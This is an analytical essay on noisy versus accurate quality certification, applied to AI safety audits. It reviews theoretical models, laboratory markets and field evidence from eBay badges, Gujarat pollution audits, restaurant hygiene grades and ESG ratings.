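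Zapechelnyuk's *Optimal quality certification* (2020) works out when schemes like this are best. Xiao's *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (2026) describes the main result. Among ratings that involve no chance, average quality is highest when the certifier sets a minimum standard and publishes exact results only above it, provided that sellers' abilities cluster around a single peak. Xiao adds that a simple pass-or-fail rating does equally well if higher abilities are always more common than lower ones.

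Xiao then allows the certifier to randomize its ratings and finds that this usually doesn't help. A minimum standard with exact results above it remains the best rating for many common distributions of ability, including bell-shaped ones. Randomizing helps when high ability is rarer than low ability but middling ability is especially scarce. The certifier can then fail every product below a standard, give a seal to every product above it, and publish detailed assessments for only some of those with seals, chosen at random.

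Weaker sellers benefit from this scheme because a seal without details makes them look like better sellers, so the certifier can raise the standard without driving them away. If the certifier publishes details most often for the weakest and strongest sellers that pass, weak sellers have a reason to improve enough to keep their details from being published, and strong sellers have a reason to stand out. Sellers in the middle invest less, but this does little harm if there are few of them.

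This randomness differs from test error, because the examiner in Xiao's model can measure quality exactly and no product below the standard gets a seal. Xiao remarks that pure noise would be useful to a certifier who wanted sellers to invest less. Applying the error process from Shapiro and Vu's model to a single seller shows how much less they would gain from investing. With α at 0.8, an extra dollar's worth of safety appears in the result 80% of the time, and buyers who know about the errors give the result only 80% weight, so the developer receives 64 cents.

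The seller in these models also has no competitor. If two competing vendors both reach the pass mark, the price falls to zero, even if one vendor's agent is much safer. A pass mark that encourages a lone developer to make its product safer may therefore have little effect on two close competitors.

### When effort doesn't guarantee the result

In the models above, the amount a developer spends on safety determines exactly how safe its product is. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, the seller's effort changes the odds of good and bad results. A certifier sees a noisy measure of performance and can commit in advance to a rule for how much of it to publish. The seller is paid what buyers expect the product to be worth after seeing what the certifier publishes.

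In the standard case, more effort makes better results more likely across the whole scale. Publishing every result exactly then produces the most effort, because ratings that group or blur results can only narrow the price gap between good and bad results, which reduces the reward for effort.

The answer changes if effort mainly makes results more consistent, as maintenance does. Suppose an audit can find an agent poor, middling or excellent, and hospitals value these at $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000. The chances of each result are 30%, 40% and 30% without careful maintenance, and 10%, 80% and 10% with it. The average value is $2,000 either way, so a developer gains nothing from maintenance if the auditor publishes exact results. If the auditor instead gives middling and excellent agents the same grade, hospitals that expect maintenance will pay $2,111 for an agent with that grade. The developer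 then averages $2,000 with maintenance and $1,778 without it, so maintenance brings in an extra $222.

These figures are only an illustration, but much safety work has a similar effect. In the example, maintenance doesn't raise the average value to hospitals, but it reduces the chance of a poor agent from 30% to 10%, which patients may care about a lot. Saeedi and Shourideh's rule for such cases is to report bad results in detail and group the good ones together.

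For ambitious research, their rule is reversed, and the certifier should group the bad results together. Ambitious effort makes both breakthroughs and failures more likely, and grouping the bad results encourages it by removing some of the penalty for failure. A certifier who followed that advice for AI agents would withhold the information that hospitals and patients most need, so the rating that best encourages effort can be a poor one for choosing a product.

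Saeedi and Shourideh also consider window dressing, meaning work that improves the measured result without improving the product. Window dressing can make it best to group results at one end of the scale, even when publishing exact results would otherwise maximise effort. Which end depends on where the measure reveals more about window dressing relative to real work. The certifier does not need to introduce random errors in any of these cases. Among ratings that never give a worse result a higher expected price, the best one either reports results exactly or sorts them into fixed bands.

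### Fees, bribes and an honest certifier

The certifiers discussed so far wanted higher quality or more effort, but a for-profit certifier may choose noise for other reasons. In *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001), Albano and Lizzeri find that a monopoly certifier raises the quality that sellers provide, though not to the level they would provide if buyers were fully informed. The certifier can achieve its preferred outcome with anything from full disclosure to partial, noisy disclosure. Noise therefore gives sellers no better incentive here than accurate reports could. The certifier can use it instead of charging a fee that depends on the result.

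The model in *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) illustrates this exchange and shows a further use for noise. A new developer arrives in each period, faces no competition, and chooses the probability e that its agent will be safe. Suppose a safe agent is worth $2,000 to buyers, an unsafe one is worth nothing, and achieving probability e costs the developer $1,000 × e². Without certification, no developer invests in safety, because buyers can't tell which agents are safe and so won't pay more for them. If buyers could see quality, every developer would make its agent safe.

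With accurate certificates, the certifier's most profitable fee is $1,000, and only safe developers pay it. A safe developer keeps the other $1,000, which is enough incentive for developers to give their products a 50% chance of being safe. The certifier earns $500 per developer on average.

The certifier can get the same investment and income by charging every developer $500 and randomizing which certificate safe agents receive. Safe agents receive gold two times in three and silver otherwise, while unsafe agents always receive silver. A silver agent has a one-in-four chance of being safe, so it sells for $500, and the developer of an unsafe agent breaks even. The developer of a safe agent expects $1,500 from its sale and again keeps $1,000 after the fee. Buyers know less than before about which agents are safe.

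Fee regulation could therefore affect what certificates reveal. After the 2008 financial crisis, American reformers proposed that rating agencies charge flat fees in advance, so that they would not earn more by giving better ratings. *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a profit-maximising certifier restricted to a flat fee discloses less detail, so that good and bad sellers become willing to pay the same amount. The model takes quality as given, and the loss of detail does not make trade less efficient in it. That loss could matter more to patients, who are not part of the trade.

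In Pollrich and Wagner's model, noise also helps a certifier resist bribes. Under the accurate scheme, an unsafe developer would pay almost $2,000 for a false certificate. Accepting the bribe would not reduce the certifier's other income in that period, since an unsafe developer would not otherwise pay a fee. But buyers would discover the agent's quality after using it and never trust the certifier again, so the certifier would lose $500 in every later period. It stays honest only if that future income is worth at least $2,000 today, so it must value a dollar in the next period at 80 cents or more.

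Under the gold and silver scheme, an unsafe developer would also pay almost $2,000 to be sure of gold, but the certifier would give up the $500 fee that this developer would have paid anyway. Cheating therefore gains the certifier $1,500, and it stays honest if it values a dollar in the next period at 75 cents or more. If its valuation falls between this threshold and the one for accurate certificates, only noisy certificates would be credible. If buyers expected bribery, they would stop paying for certificates and developers would stop investing, so noise could prevent the market from failing.

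Noise can even increase investment in this model. Safe developers may also want to pay a bribe to avoid the risk of getting silver. If their bribes are the certifier's main temptation, the certifier can stay honest by giving gold to safe developers more often, which also makes safety more rewarding. With a cost of $667 × e³ instead of $1,000 × e², certifiers that value a dollar next period at 62 to 63 cents have to do this. The probability of safety then rises from about 58% to as much as 62%. Pollrich and Wagner caution that the effect on welfare is not a general result, since it depends on how buyers react to suspected fraud.

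The gold certificate keeps the certifier honest because only safe agents can receive it legitimately, so one unsafe agent with gold proves that somebody cheated. If unsafe agents sometimes received gold through honest error, buyers could not tell errors from bribery. They would have to punish an honest certifier for its mistakes or let a dishonest one pass off bribes as mistakes. Pollrich and Wagner prove that such a scheme can't sustain honesty where accurate disclosure fails to. Their argument therefore gives no reason to expect honesty from an AI auditor that sometimes overlooks dangerous behaviour, as real ones presumably do. Nor does it give reason to expect honesty from one whose mistakes stay hidden for years, since the threat of losing future business depends on buyers finding out.

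With more than two levels of quality, the certifier can reduce the temptation to take bribes without using chance. In an example with products worth 0, 0.5 and 1, Pollrich and Wagner compare exact certificates with a single certificate for everything above zero. An honest certifier earns the same profit either way. The single certificate is worth 0.75, so nobody would pay a larger bribe for it, whereas a false top grade could sell for almost 1. With the single certificate, the certifier stays honest if it values a dollar in the next period at 80 cents or more, compared with 84 cents under exact grading.

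## What laboratory markets showed

The calculations so far assume that sellers cut prices as far as they can and that buyers draw exact conclusions from every certificate. People may do neither, so experiments are a useful check. In Shapiro and Vu's experiment, which had two competing sellers, noisy certification earned sellers more than accurate certification. It earned less than accurate certification in an earlier experiment with a single seller, run by Huh and colleagues, including Shapiro.

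### Two sellers and two buyers

Between 2021 and 2023, 152 students at Phenikaa University in Vietnam took part in eight sessions of Shapiro and Vu's experiment. In each round, a computer sorted each session's participants into groups of four, made two sellers and two buyers, and gave each seller two units of a product whose quality only that seller knew. In some sessions, quality was equally likely to be any whole number from 50 to 100 (the wide range). In others, it ran from 80 to 100 (the narrow range).

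Each session had either no certification, accurate certification or noisy certification. A seller who wanted a certificate paid a fee of 10, 15, 20 or 25, saw the result and decided whether to publish it. Other sellers could claim any quality, and buyers could tell these claims from certified results. In the noisy sessions, accuracy varied between 0.5 and 0.9 from round to round, and everyone knew the current level. The two sellers then set their prices, and each buyer bought from one of them or from neither. Buyers earned the product's true quality minus its price. After each round, everyone saw the true qualities and the computer formed new groups.

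The table shows averages per round.

| | Wide, none | Wide, accurate | Wide, noisy | Narrow, none | Narrow, accurate | Narrow, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's profit after fees | 48.75 | 42.61 | 44.83 | 49.24 | 45.82 | 64.06 |
| Seller's profit before fees | 48.75 | 51.88 | 52.31 | 49.24 | 54.88 | 68.41 |
| Buyer's profit | 9.46 | 16.78 | 4.48 | 39.28 | 36.17 | 15.33 |
| Price asked | 70.91 | 63.59 | 75.27 | 55.69 | 60.28 | 78.73 |
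| Sellers who paid for certification | – | 55% | 45% | – | 56% | 27% |
| Buyers who bought | 79% | 89% | 74% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Profit per participant after fees | 29.10 | 29.69 | 24.65 | 44.26 | 40.99 | 39.70 |
| Profit per participant before fees | 29.10 | 34.33 | 28.40 | 44.26 | 45.52 | 41.87 |

In the narrow range, sellers earned 40% more after fees under noisy certification than under accurate certification, while buyers earned less than half as much. In the wide range, sellers gained only about 2, mostly by spending less on fees, and the gain was not statistically significant. Buyers there lost about 12, more than five times what sellers gained.

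Sellers asked for higher prices under noise in both ranges, but in the wide range they also lost customers. The model assumes that everybody buys, yet these lost sales explain nearly all of the economic damage. Purchases and combined profits before fees were both 17% lower under noisy certification than under accurate certification. Dividing those profits by the number of purchases gives the average quality of the products bought, which was about 77 in both cases.

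Buyers also treated the lack of a published result as bad news, as the theory predicts. When neither seller in the wide range published a result, 69% of buyers bought under accurate certification and 63% under noisy certification, compared with 79% where certification did not exist. There was no such drop in the narrow range, presumably because even the worst product there was worth 80.

Shapiro and Vu conclude that buyers earn most under accurate certification, but their figures support this only for the wide range. In the narrow range, buyers did slightly better with no certification, and so did buyers and sellers combined, once fees are counted. The hospital examples gave the same result for products that are always worth having.

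Prices gradually fell and buyers' profits rose over the sessions, so Shapiro and Vu repeated the comparison using only rounds 11 onward. Sellers in the narrow range still earned far more under noise (62.3 versus 43.2), and buyers still earned far less. The small difference in combined profits after fees disappeared.

### Too many certificates

Sellers bought accurate certificates much more often than the theory predicts. If buyers care only about averages, the seller's profit formula in Shapiro and Vu's Proposition 3 gives the quality above which an accurate certificate is worth its fee. The predictions below are not in the paper; they apply that formula to the laboratory markets, adjusted for the two buyers in each.

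| Fee | Wide, predicted | Wide, accurate | Wide, noisy | Narrow, predicted | Narrow, accurate | Narrow, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 63% | 54% | 33% | 67% | 32% |
| 15 | 45% | 58% | 43% | 14% | 64% | 38% |
| 20 | 37% | 48% | 45% | 5% | 58% | 20% |
| 25 | 29% | 50% | 37% | 0% | 33% | 18% |

In the narrow range, the model predicts that 13% of sellers on average would pay for a certificate, or 19% with loss aversion at b = 1, but 56% did. Products in this range are so similar that, in the model, even the best one earns only a small premium, so most certificates should not have been worth their price. Noise raised sellers' profits by 18 points, about 5 of which came from sellers spending less on certificates.

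However, the theory may understate what a certificate was worth to sellers in these markets. Sellers charged much more than the theory predicts, so each sale gained through a certificate brought in more money.

### Whether noise caused the sellers' gain

The other 13 or 14 points in the narrow range must have come from higher prices. Shapiro and Vu attribute the higher prices to the differentiation effect and say their results fit loss-averse buyers better than risk-neutral ones. Their figures give several reasons to doubt this explanation.

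Only 25% of sellers in the noisy narrow-range markets published a certificate. If the two sellers in a market decided independently, buyers saw no certificate in about 56% of markets. In the model, the price in those markets is zero, as it is when certification is unavailable.

Sellers must have earned well over 49, the average in the narrow-range session without certification, even in markets where nobody had a certificate to show, and differences between certificates can't explain that. If sellers in those markets had earned only 49, sellers in the remaining markets would have had to earn about 93 each to bring the overall average up to 68 before fees. Prices would then have averaged around 56 in the markets without certificates and about 100, the value of the best possible product, in the rest. The actual prices were much too close together for that, with a standard deviation of 11.

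Sellers did not compete in the way the model assumes, either. If both sellers published accurate results and followed the pricing rule, each would earn an average of 7 per round in the narrow range and 17 in the wide range. They earned 55 and 52 before fees. Without certification they should have earned nothing, but they earned 49 in both ranges. Laboratory sellers often keep profits above the predicted level when there are only two of them. Shapiro and Vu cite an experiment by Dufwenberg and Gneezy in which pairs of sellers kept prices above the predicted level but groups of three or more did not. The gain attributed to noise is about twice the total profit that the pricing rule allows under accurate certification, so it is hard to treat that gain as a measurement of anything in the model.

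The model also implies that profits change gradually as accuracy approaches 1. In the narrow range they did not.

| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's profit before fees | 60.73 | 65.38 | 72.85 | 70.25 | 72.85 | 54.88 |
| Price asked | 73.15 | 80.58 | 81.78 | 79.53 | 78.63 | 60.28 |
| Buyer's profit | 21.08 | 11.95 | 11.58 | 17.25 | 14.08 | 36.17 |

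Within the noisy session, sellers tended to earn more when certification was more accurate. The big drop comes between accuracy levels of 0.9 and 1. Perhaps people treat a certainly correct result very differently from a probably correct one, but the last column also comes from a different group of students.

That second possibility is serious because, going by the participant numbers, each narrow-range treatment had only one session, with 12 people under accurate certification and 20 under noisy certification. The significance tests treat the 144 and 200 seller results as independent observations, but the same few people met repeatedly, saw each other's prices and could learn from them. If a handful of students in the noisy session asked high prices early on and the others followed, the results would look just like an effect of noise, and only more sessions could distinguish the two.

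Prices were also about 12 points higher under noise in the wide range, which appears to have had two sessions each of accurate and noisy certification. It therefore seems fairly likely that noise raised prices. The evidence that it raised profits comes almost entirely from comparing one group of 12 students with one group of 20.

### Loss aversion or disagreement

About half of the participants also accepted or rejected a series of gambles, each with an even chance of winning a fixed sum or losing an equal or smaller sum. Shapiro and Vu calculate a median loss aversion of 2.25 from the 56 people who gave usable answers. They call this number b, but it is the ratio of gain to loss at which people were just willing to gamble, which corresponds to a b of about 1.25 in their own utility function. None of the gambles lost money on average, so the test could not detect the loss tolerance that Chapman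 and colleagues found in much of the American public.

Shapiro and Vu used these answers only to check that the participants were about as loss-averse as people in other studies. They did not test whether noise was more profitable when buyers were more loss-averse. That would have been difficult anyway, because they had so few measurements and the buyers changed every round.

A b of 1.25 is also far too low for the model to predict what happened. When every quality level is equally likely, as in the laboratory, and the same sellers apply with and without noise, a small amount of noise raises profits only if b is above about 16. Shapiro and Vu do not calculate this threshold, but it can be worked out from the formulas in the proof of their Proposition 5. It is so high because noise creates doubt about certified products as well as uncertified ones. In the two-type hospital example, a certified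 agent was always safe, so the buyer's dislike of doubt counted against only the uncertified agent. In the laboratory markets, it would count against certified and uncertified products almost equally.

Shapiro and Vu suggest another factor, which doesn't depend on loss aversion. Buyers who see an accurate result all know the product's quality, but they may interpret a noisy result or an unverified claim differently from one another. A seller can then raise its price and still keep the buyer with the highest opinion of its product. The model rules this out by assuming that all buyers draw the same correct conclusion.

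In support of this explanation, sellers' unverified claims raised their profits by a statistically detectable amount only in the noisy sessions, though the evidence was weak in the narrow range. But buyers should disagree at least as much when nothing is certified, yet the narrow-range session without certification had the lowest prices of all. Disagreement therefore seems to be at most a partial explanation. Where it does raise prices, better instructions for reading a certificate might remove the sellers' gain without making the certificate more accurate.

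### Why a single seller lost from noise

In the single-seller experiment, Huh and colleagues found that accurate certification was the most profitable, followed by no certification and then noisy certification, which was accurate half the time. The hospital example with one vendor, a $300 fee and b = 1 gave the same order.

Competition is the most natural way to reconcile the two experiments. Buyers' doubts only cost a lone seller money, but they can benefit a seller with a close competitor if they weaken competition or make buyers value the rival's product even less than the seller's own.

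The two experiments also used different amounts of noise. In Shapiro and Vu's markets, an accuracy of 0.5 was worse for sellers than any of the higher levels. In the wide range, sellers earned slightly less after fees at 0.5 than under accurate certification (41.58 against 42.61), which agrees with the single-seller result. In the narrow range, they still earned about 12 more than under accurate certification, so the level of accuracy can't explain the whole difference between the experiments. The narrow-range result may also partly reflect the particular people who took part.

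The single-seller experiment is in one respect the better evidence that buyers dislike uncertainty. If buyers cared only about averages, a lone seller would have done best with no certification, but the seller did better with accurate certification. Either loss aversion or ordinary risk aversion could explain this result, but in both cases buyers seem to have paid extra for certainty.

This suggests that an AI developer with no close competitor should want accurate certificates. Noisy certificates are more likely to appeal to developers whose products are hard to tell apart.

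### Experiments in which sellers choose quality

In both experiments, a computer assigned product quality at random. A seller with a poor product could hide or overstate its quality but not improve it, so neither experiment tests whether noisy certification leads developers to invest in safety.

In most of Shapiro and Vu's comparisons, introducing certification helped sellers with above-average products and hurt the rest. The exception was noisy certification in the narrow-range markets, where both groups earned more than they did without certification. Higher profits for both groups do not necessarily mean a higher return to safety.

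Other experiments let sellers choose the quality of their products. Cason and Gangadharan (1999), in *Environmental Labeling and Incomplete Consumer Information in Laboratory Markets*, set up a market in which buyers valued environmentally cleaner goods but could not recognise them before buying. Letting sellers build reputations or make unverified claims sometimes increased the number of clean goods. Quality improved reliably only when an outside body verified the sellers' claims for a fee.

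A noisy test can also be better than none. In Spitzer, Huck and Tyran (2026), *Product Testing in Markets for Experience Goods*, buyers could pay for an informative but imperfect signal of quality before deciding whether to buy. Cheap signals made the market more efficient, though by less than the theory predicted. Expensive signals also improved efficiency, even though the theory predicted no effect. The comparison was with a market without signals, so these results support imperfect testing over no testing, but not over accurate testing.

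The most direct evidence on investment comes from *Product quality and third-party certification in potential lemons markets* (Yan, Vossler and Gilpatric, 2020). Sellers in the experiment chose how much effort to put into quality, and either the seller or the buyer could pay a third party to certify the result. Having certification improved outcomes, and more people used it when it was cheaper. Making certification error-prone reduced sellers' effort and social welfare.

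This agrees with the earlier calculation for a lone developer, in which errors reduced the reward for extra safety. It is evidence against the idea that certification errors would generally lead developers to make safer products. Yan and colleagues also found less difference than they expected between certificates bought by sellers and those bought by buyers. Their theory predicted more effort when buyers can order the test, but the laboratory results suggested that seller-bought certification was the more robust way to improve the market. The fact that AI developers pay for their own audits is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect those audits to be bad at encouraging safety.

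However, Yan and colleagues focus on a seller's incentive to invest rather than on price competition between close rivals, where the theory allows noise to help. The earlier extension of Shapiro and Vu's model predicted that noise would slightly raise the return to safety when most developers are already safe and only the safe ones apply for certification. None of these experiments tests that prediction. Shapiro and Vu's design could test it with an added stage in which sellers pay for a better product before deciding whether to certify it, and with enough separate sessions to distinguish the effect of noise from the habits of one group.

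## What happened in other industries when certificates changed

In Yan and colleagues' laboratory experiment, sellers put less effort into quality when certification made mistakes. It is hard to find a case outside the laboratory in which a certifier changed only its error rate. Real certifiers change what they measure, what standard they require or how they pay their examiners, often several at once. A redesign of eBay's badge for good sellers comes closest to testing the effect of accuracy alone.

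### A less noisy badge

Before 2016, an eBay seller could not hold the Top Rated badge if more than 2% of its orders had a "defect". Defects included neutral feedback and a low rating for shipping speed, even if the courier had caused the delay. In February 2016, eBay dropped most buyer reports from the criteria. The new rules counted only orders the seller had cancelled and complaints eBay had decided against the seller as defects, and lowered the limit to 0.5%. They also limited late deliveries to 5%, judged mainly from tracking data.

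This removed both noise and bias. Suppose 1% of buyers complain however well a seller performs. Under the old badge, a flawless seller with 100 orders, the minimum to qualify, is allowed two complaints and has an 8% chance of getting more through bad luck alone. A flawless seller with 2,000 orders is allowed 40 and almost never gets more. In a category where 3% of buyers complain, the small seller fails 58% of the time and the large one nearly always. The large seller fails because the old badge was biased against everyone in that category, not because of bad luck.

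Hui and colleagues followed 380,978 sellers in 336 product categories from October 2014 to August 2016. All but the smallest sellers did better on the new criteria after eBay announced them, with the largest improvement in the first month. The study doesn't report the size of the overall improvement, to protect eBay's data. Among sellers close to the new limit for late deliveries, those who had been just failing, with 5% to 6% of deliveries late, improved by 0.62 percentage points relative to those who had been just passing, with 4% to 5% late.

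The price premium for badged sellers over unbadged ones selling the same product in the same week also rose slightly, from 1.5% to 1.8%. The increase is consistent with noise blurring the difference between sellers, but it is weak evidence for or against loss aversion, because in the two-vendor hospital example accuracy raises the price advantage of a lone certificate whether b is 0 or 1. The premium also doesn't show how sellers' total profits changed, since Hui and colleagues could not observe the cost of effort.

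Sellers improved only on what the badge measured. The shares of items that never arrived or didn't match their description did not change systematically, nor did the share of positive feedback. The journal version of the study, published in 2025, also shows that in markets where eBay's data agreed better with buyers' own reports, buyers valued the badge more and were more likely to buy on eBay again. In an interview in Sifat and Alam (2026), *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, the researchers advise platforms to assume that sellers will aim for whatever thresholds the platforms set, and to watch for declining quality in anything the badge doesn't measure.

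All sellers faced the new rules at the same time, so there was no clean control group, and comparing categories doesn't solve the problem. Sellers improved less in the harsh categories, where the redesign removed the most noise. If accuracy alone drove effort, they should have improved most there. Hui and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to the removal of bias. Many sellers there had already been performing well enough to offset unfair complaints, so they met the new standard without trying harder.

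Before the redesign, harsh categories had more very good sellers and more very poor ones than lenient categories did, which fits the idea that noise discourages some sellers. Perhaps some sellers overperformed to be safe while others gave up on the badge. But harsh categories also differed in bias, and the pattern could partly reflect which sellers had survived in them.

### Why some sellers eased off

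Hui and colleagues point out that removing noise from a pass/fail badge can also reduce effort. Suppose a seller gets a badge if its true performance plus luck reaches a pass mark, and luck has a standard deviation of either 1 point or half a point. The table shows how many percentage points a seller adds to its chance of a badge by improving its performance by a tenth of a point.

| Seller's true performance | More noise (1 point) | Less noise (half a point) |
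|---|---|---|
| 1 point below the mark | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| At the mark | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 1 point above | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 points above | 0.5 | 0.0 |

When certification is less noisy, sellers near the pass mark have much more reason to improve, but sellers further away have less reason to. A seller two points above the mark, for example, can put in less effort without risking its badge.

On eBay, the sellers who had performed best before the announcement slipped towards the new thresholds afterwards. This is the clearest field result in favour of noise, because it suggests that uncertainty had kept good sellers working harder than they needed to. But some of the slippage may not reflect reduced effort, because Hui and colleagues grouped sellers by their earlier performance, and an unusually good year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The gap between sellers just above and just below the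 late-delivery limit was steady before the announcement, but grouping sellers by their average over that whole period would have made it look steady anyway.

Even if the effect is real, random errors are a poor remedy. A certifier could instead add a higher grade, which would give good sellers something further to aim for without failing any of them by mistake. *From High Bar to Uneven Bars* describes a field experiment in which a large online marketplace added a tier that was easier to reach than its top one. This increased demand for good new sellers and strengthened their incentive to provide quality. The experiment tested a more detailed badge rather than random errors, but it shows that a certifier can strengthen incentives by revealing more about sellers.

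### A stricter badge

eBay had introduced the Top Rated badge in 2009 to replace an easier one. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Raising the Bar*, compared about 400 product categories, in some of which fewer than 10% of badged sellers stood to lose their badge and in others as many as half.

Where the share of badged sellers fell by 10% more, the number of new sellers rose by 1.2% more over three months, and their average quality by 0.6% more. Quality here means the share of all a seller's transactions that received positive feedback. The effect on the number of new sellers faded within a year, but the effect on their quality lasted.

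Existing sellers changed much less. In the first six months, quality clearly rose only among sellers who lost their badge and regained it within three months. Extra effort may explain this rise, but the group would look better even if few of them tried harder, because only sellers who performed well in the meantime could regain the badge. The stricter badge seems to have worked more by changing who entered the market than by getting sellers to try harder.

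Over three months, prices relative to the average for the same product rose by about 5% for sellers who kept their badge and by 3% for those who had never had one, and fell slightly for those who lost it. Sellers who had never had a badge gained because buyers now had to allow for the good sellers in that group who had lost theirs. Certification errors that fail good sellers would help uncertified sellers in the same way.

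The price increase for unbadged sellers is also a rough check on loss aversion. If unbadged sellers had all been equally poor before, Shapiro and Vu's formula implies that adding a few better ones would raise the price only if b were below about 1. eBay's buyers therefore showed no sign of preferring sellers known to be poor over sellers of uncertain quality, as buyers with a higher b would. This check is weak because unbadged sellers probably already varied in quality, the price comparison had no control group, and eBay had also started promoting badged sellers in its search results.

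A stricter badge may also help the worst sellers. The American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), a summary of the published study, reports that the stricter badge brought in more sellers of both very high and very low quality. In the 2019 draft, only the change among very high-quality sellers was statistically clear. For ordinary goods, a few more bad sellers may be acceptable, and Hui and colleagues estimate that buyers gained about 2% overall. The trade-off would be worse for a product that can harm people who didn't buy it.

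Evidence from eBay's British site supports one part of the theory of competing sellers. *Market structure, reputation, and the value of quality certification*, by Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, compared near-identical listings and found that a badge increased demand more where few other sellers had one and where competition was stronger. Similarly, in the two-vendor model, a certificate is valuable only when the rival lacks one. But the study measured a badge's value to the seller who held it. Sellers as a group could still be no better off if badges were given at random to equally good sellers.

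### Auditors chosen by the firms they audit

The strongest evidence that certification can change what firms do comes from an experiment on auditor bias. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting industrial plants must submit a yearly audit to the regulator, and they had traditionally chosen and paid their own auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues checked the audit results by sending independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same plants.

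For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors therefore passed at least 52 of every 59 plants that should have failed. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with a fifth of the engineers'. The audits hid clean plants as well as dirty ones, because auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the engineers found. They may have done so because inventing an unremarkable figure was cheaper than measuring a good one.

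The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new audit system for two years. An outside body chose each plant's auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers rechecked 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant as compliant. The reform cut this rate by about 80%. Pollution from plants under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old one, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

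Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed one, so the difference didn't come simply from using more honest firms. Higher pay probably mattered too. Plants under the old system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than the measurements would have cost, while the reformed system paid 45,000. Reported pollution at the reformed plants also jumped when the accuracy bonus began. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the main changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one had the largest effect. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

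These results don't directly answer whether random errors reduce effort, because the errors in the old audits mostly favoured the plants, and the plants were trying to avoid a regulator's penalties rather than win customers from a rival. Accurate audits might also have achieved much less without those penalties, which were substantial. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about one in ten of the plants at least once.

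### Restaurant grades and unreliable inspectors

For years, the best-known success story about published quality grades came from Los Angeles County. The county already inspected restaurants, but in 1998 it began issuing letter grades to display in their windows, and most of its cities soon made display compulsory. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that the letter grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurants with an A also began to earn about 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before. More generous inspectors could have explained the higher scores, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital admissions for food-related illness and found that they fell by 20% relative to the rest of California.

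Later evidence has weakened that last finding. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. It found that southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak before grading began, and that admissions had started falling well before 1998. Jin and Leslie's method detects nearly the same benefit in other southern Californian counties, where restaurant grading had not changed. In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that illness in Los Angeles fell relative to the rest of the state, but agree that the fall is not statistically significant when they compare Los Angeles only with its southern neighbours.

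Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, and those findings may well be right. Without the fall in illness, however, it is much harder to tell whether scores rose because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. The original study also examined publishing grades where there had been none, so even if all its results held, it would not show that more accurate grades work better.

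Later work on restaurants does deal with errors. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, two of them closely. It found that grades were inflated in San Diego, while New York's inspectors varied so much that a restaurant's grade depended partly on who visited. This noise is close to the random error in Shapiro and Vu's model, but inspection records can't show whether it led restaurants to raise their prices or clean less.

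There is some evidence that buyers stop paying attention to noisy grades. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Figlio and Lucas, in which school grades at first affected local house prices, but the effect shrank over time because the grades varied randomly. Families seem to have learned that a good grade one year was a poor predictor of the next year's grade. This blurring effect would reduce a school's reward for improving.

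Restaurants may respond more to hygiene inspections when customers can't miss the results. The study *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp in San Francisco reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced it by another 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were then less likely to get a second one. The inspections hadn't changed, so the gain came from showing buyers existing results.

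### Ratings that disagree

Agencies that rate companies' environmental and social performance often disagree, so their ratings are a good place to look for the effects of unreliable certificates. In 2022, Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their ratings. More than half of the disagreement arose because the agencies measured the same things differently, and most of the rest because they included different things. They also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced its scores on particular topics.

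Disagreement on this scale differs from random error. Two agencies may each accurately measure different things, and an agency that favours a company on every measure is biased towards it. Berg and his co-authors argue that mixed signals make companies less motivated to improve, since raising one score may do nothing for another. That is plausible, but their study measures disagreement, not companies' efforts to improve. Disagreement also lets a company advertise its best rating and omit the rest, much as a developer who can retake a test can hide its failures.

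### Certificates and disappointed buyers

None of these studies measured how loss-averse the buyers were, or compared sellers whose customers differed in loss aversion. *Quality Certifications Influence User-Generated Ratings* (Meister and Reinholtz, 2025) comes closest to the psychology in Shapiro and Vu's model. Meister and Reinholtz analysed more than 1.5 million ratings and found that certifying a seller, as Airbnb does with its Superhost badge, lowers its later ratings.

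A natural explanation is that guests expect more from a certified host and judge the same stay more harshly. If so, a certificate helps set the reference point, as the model assumes. But this wouldn't show that guests feel disappointment more strongly than pleasant surprise, because someone who weighed the two equally would also give a lower rating after expecting more.

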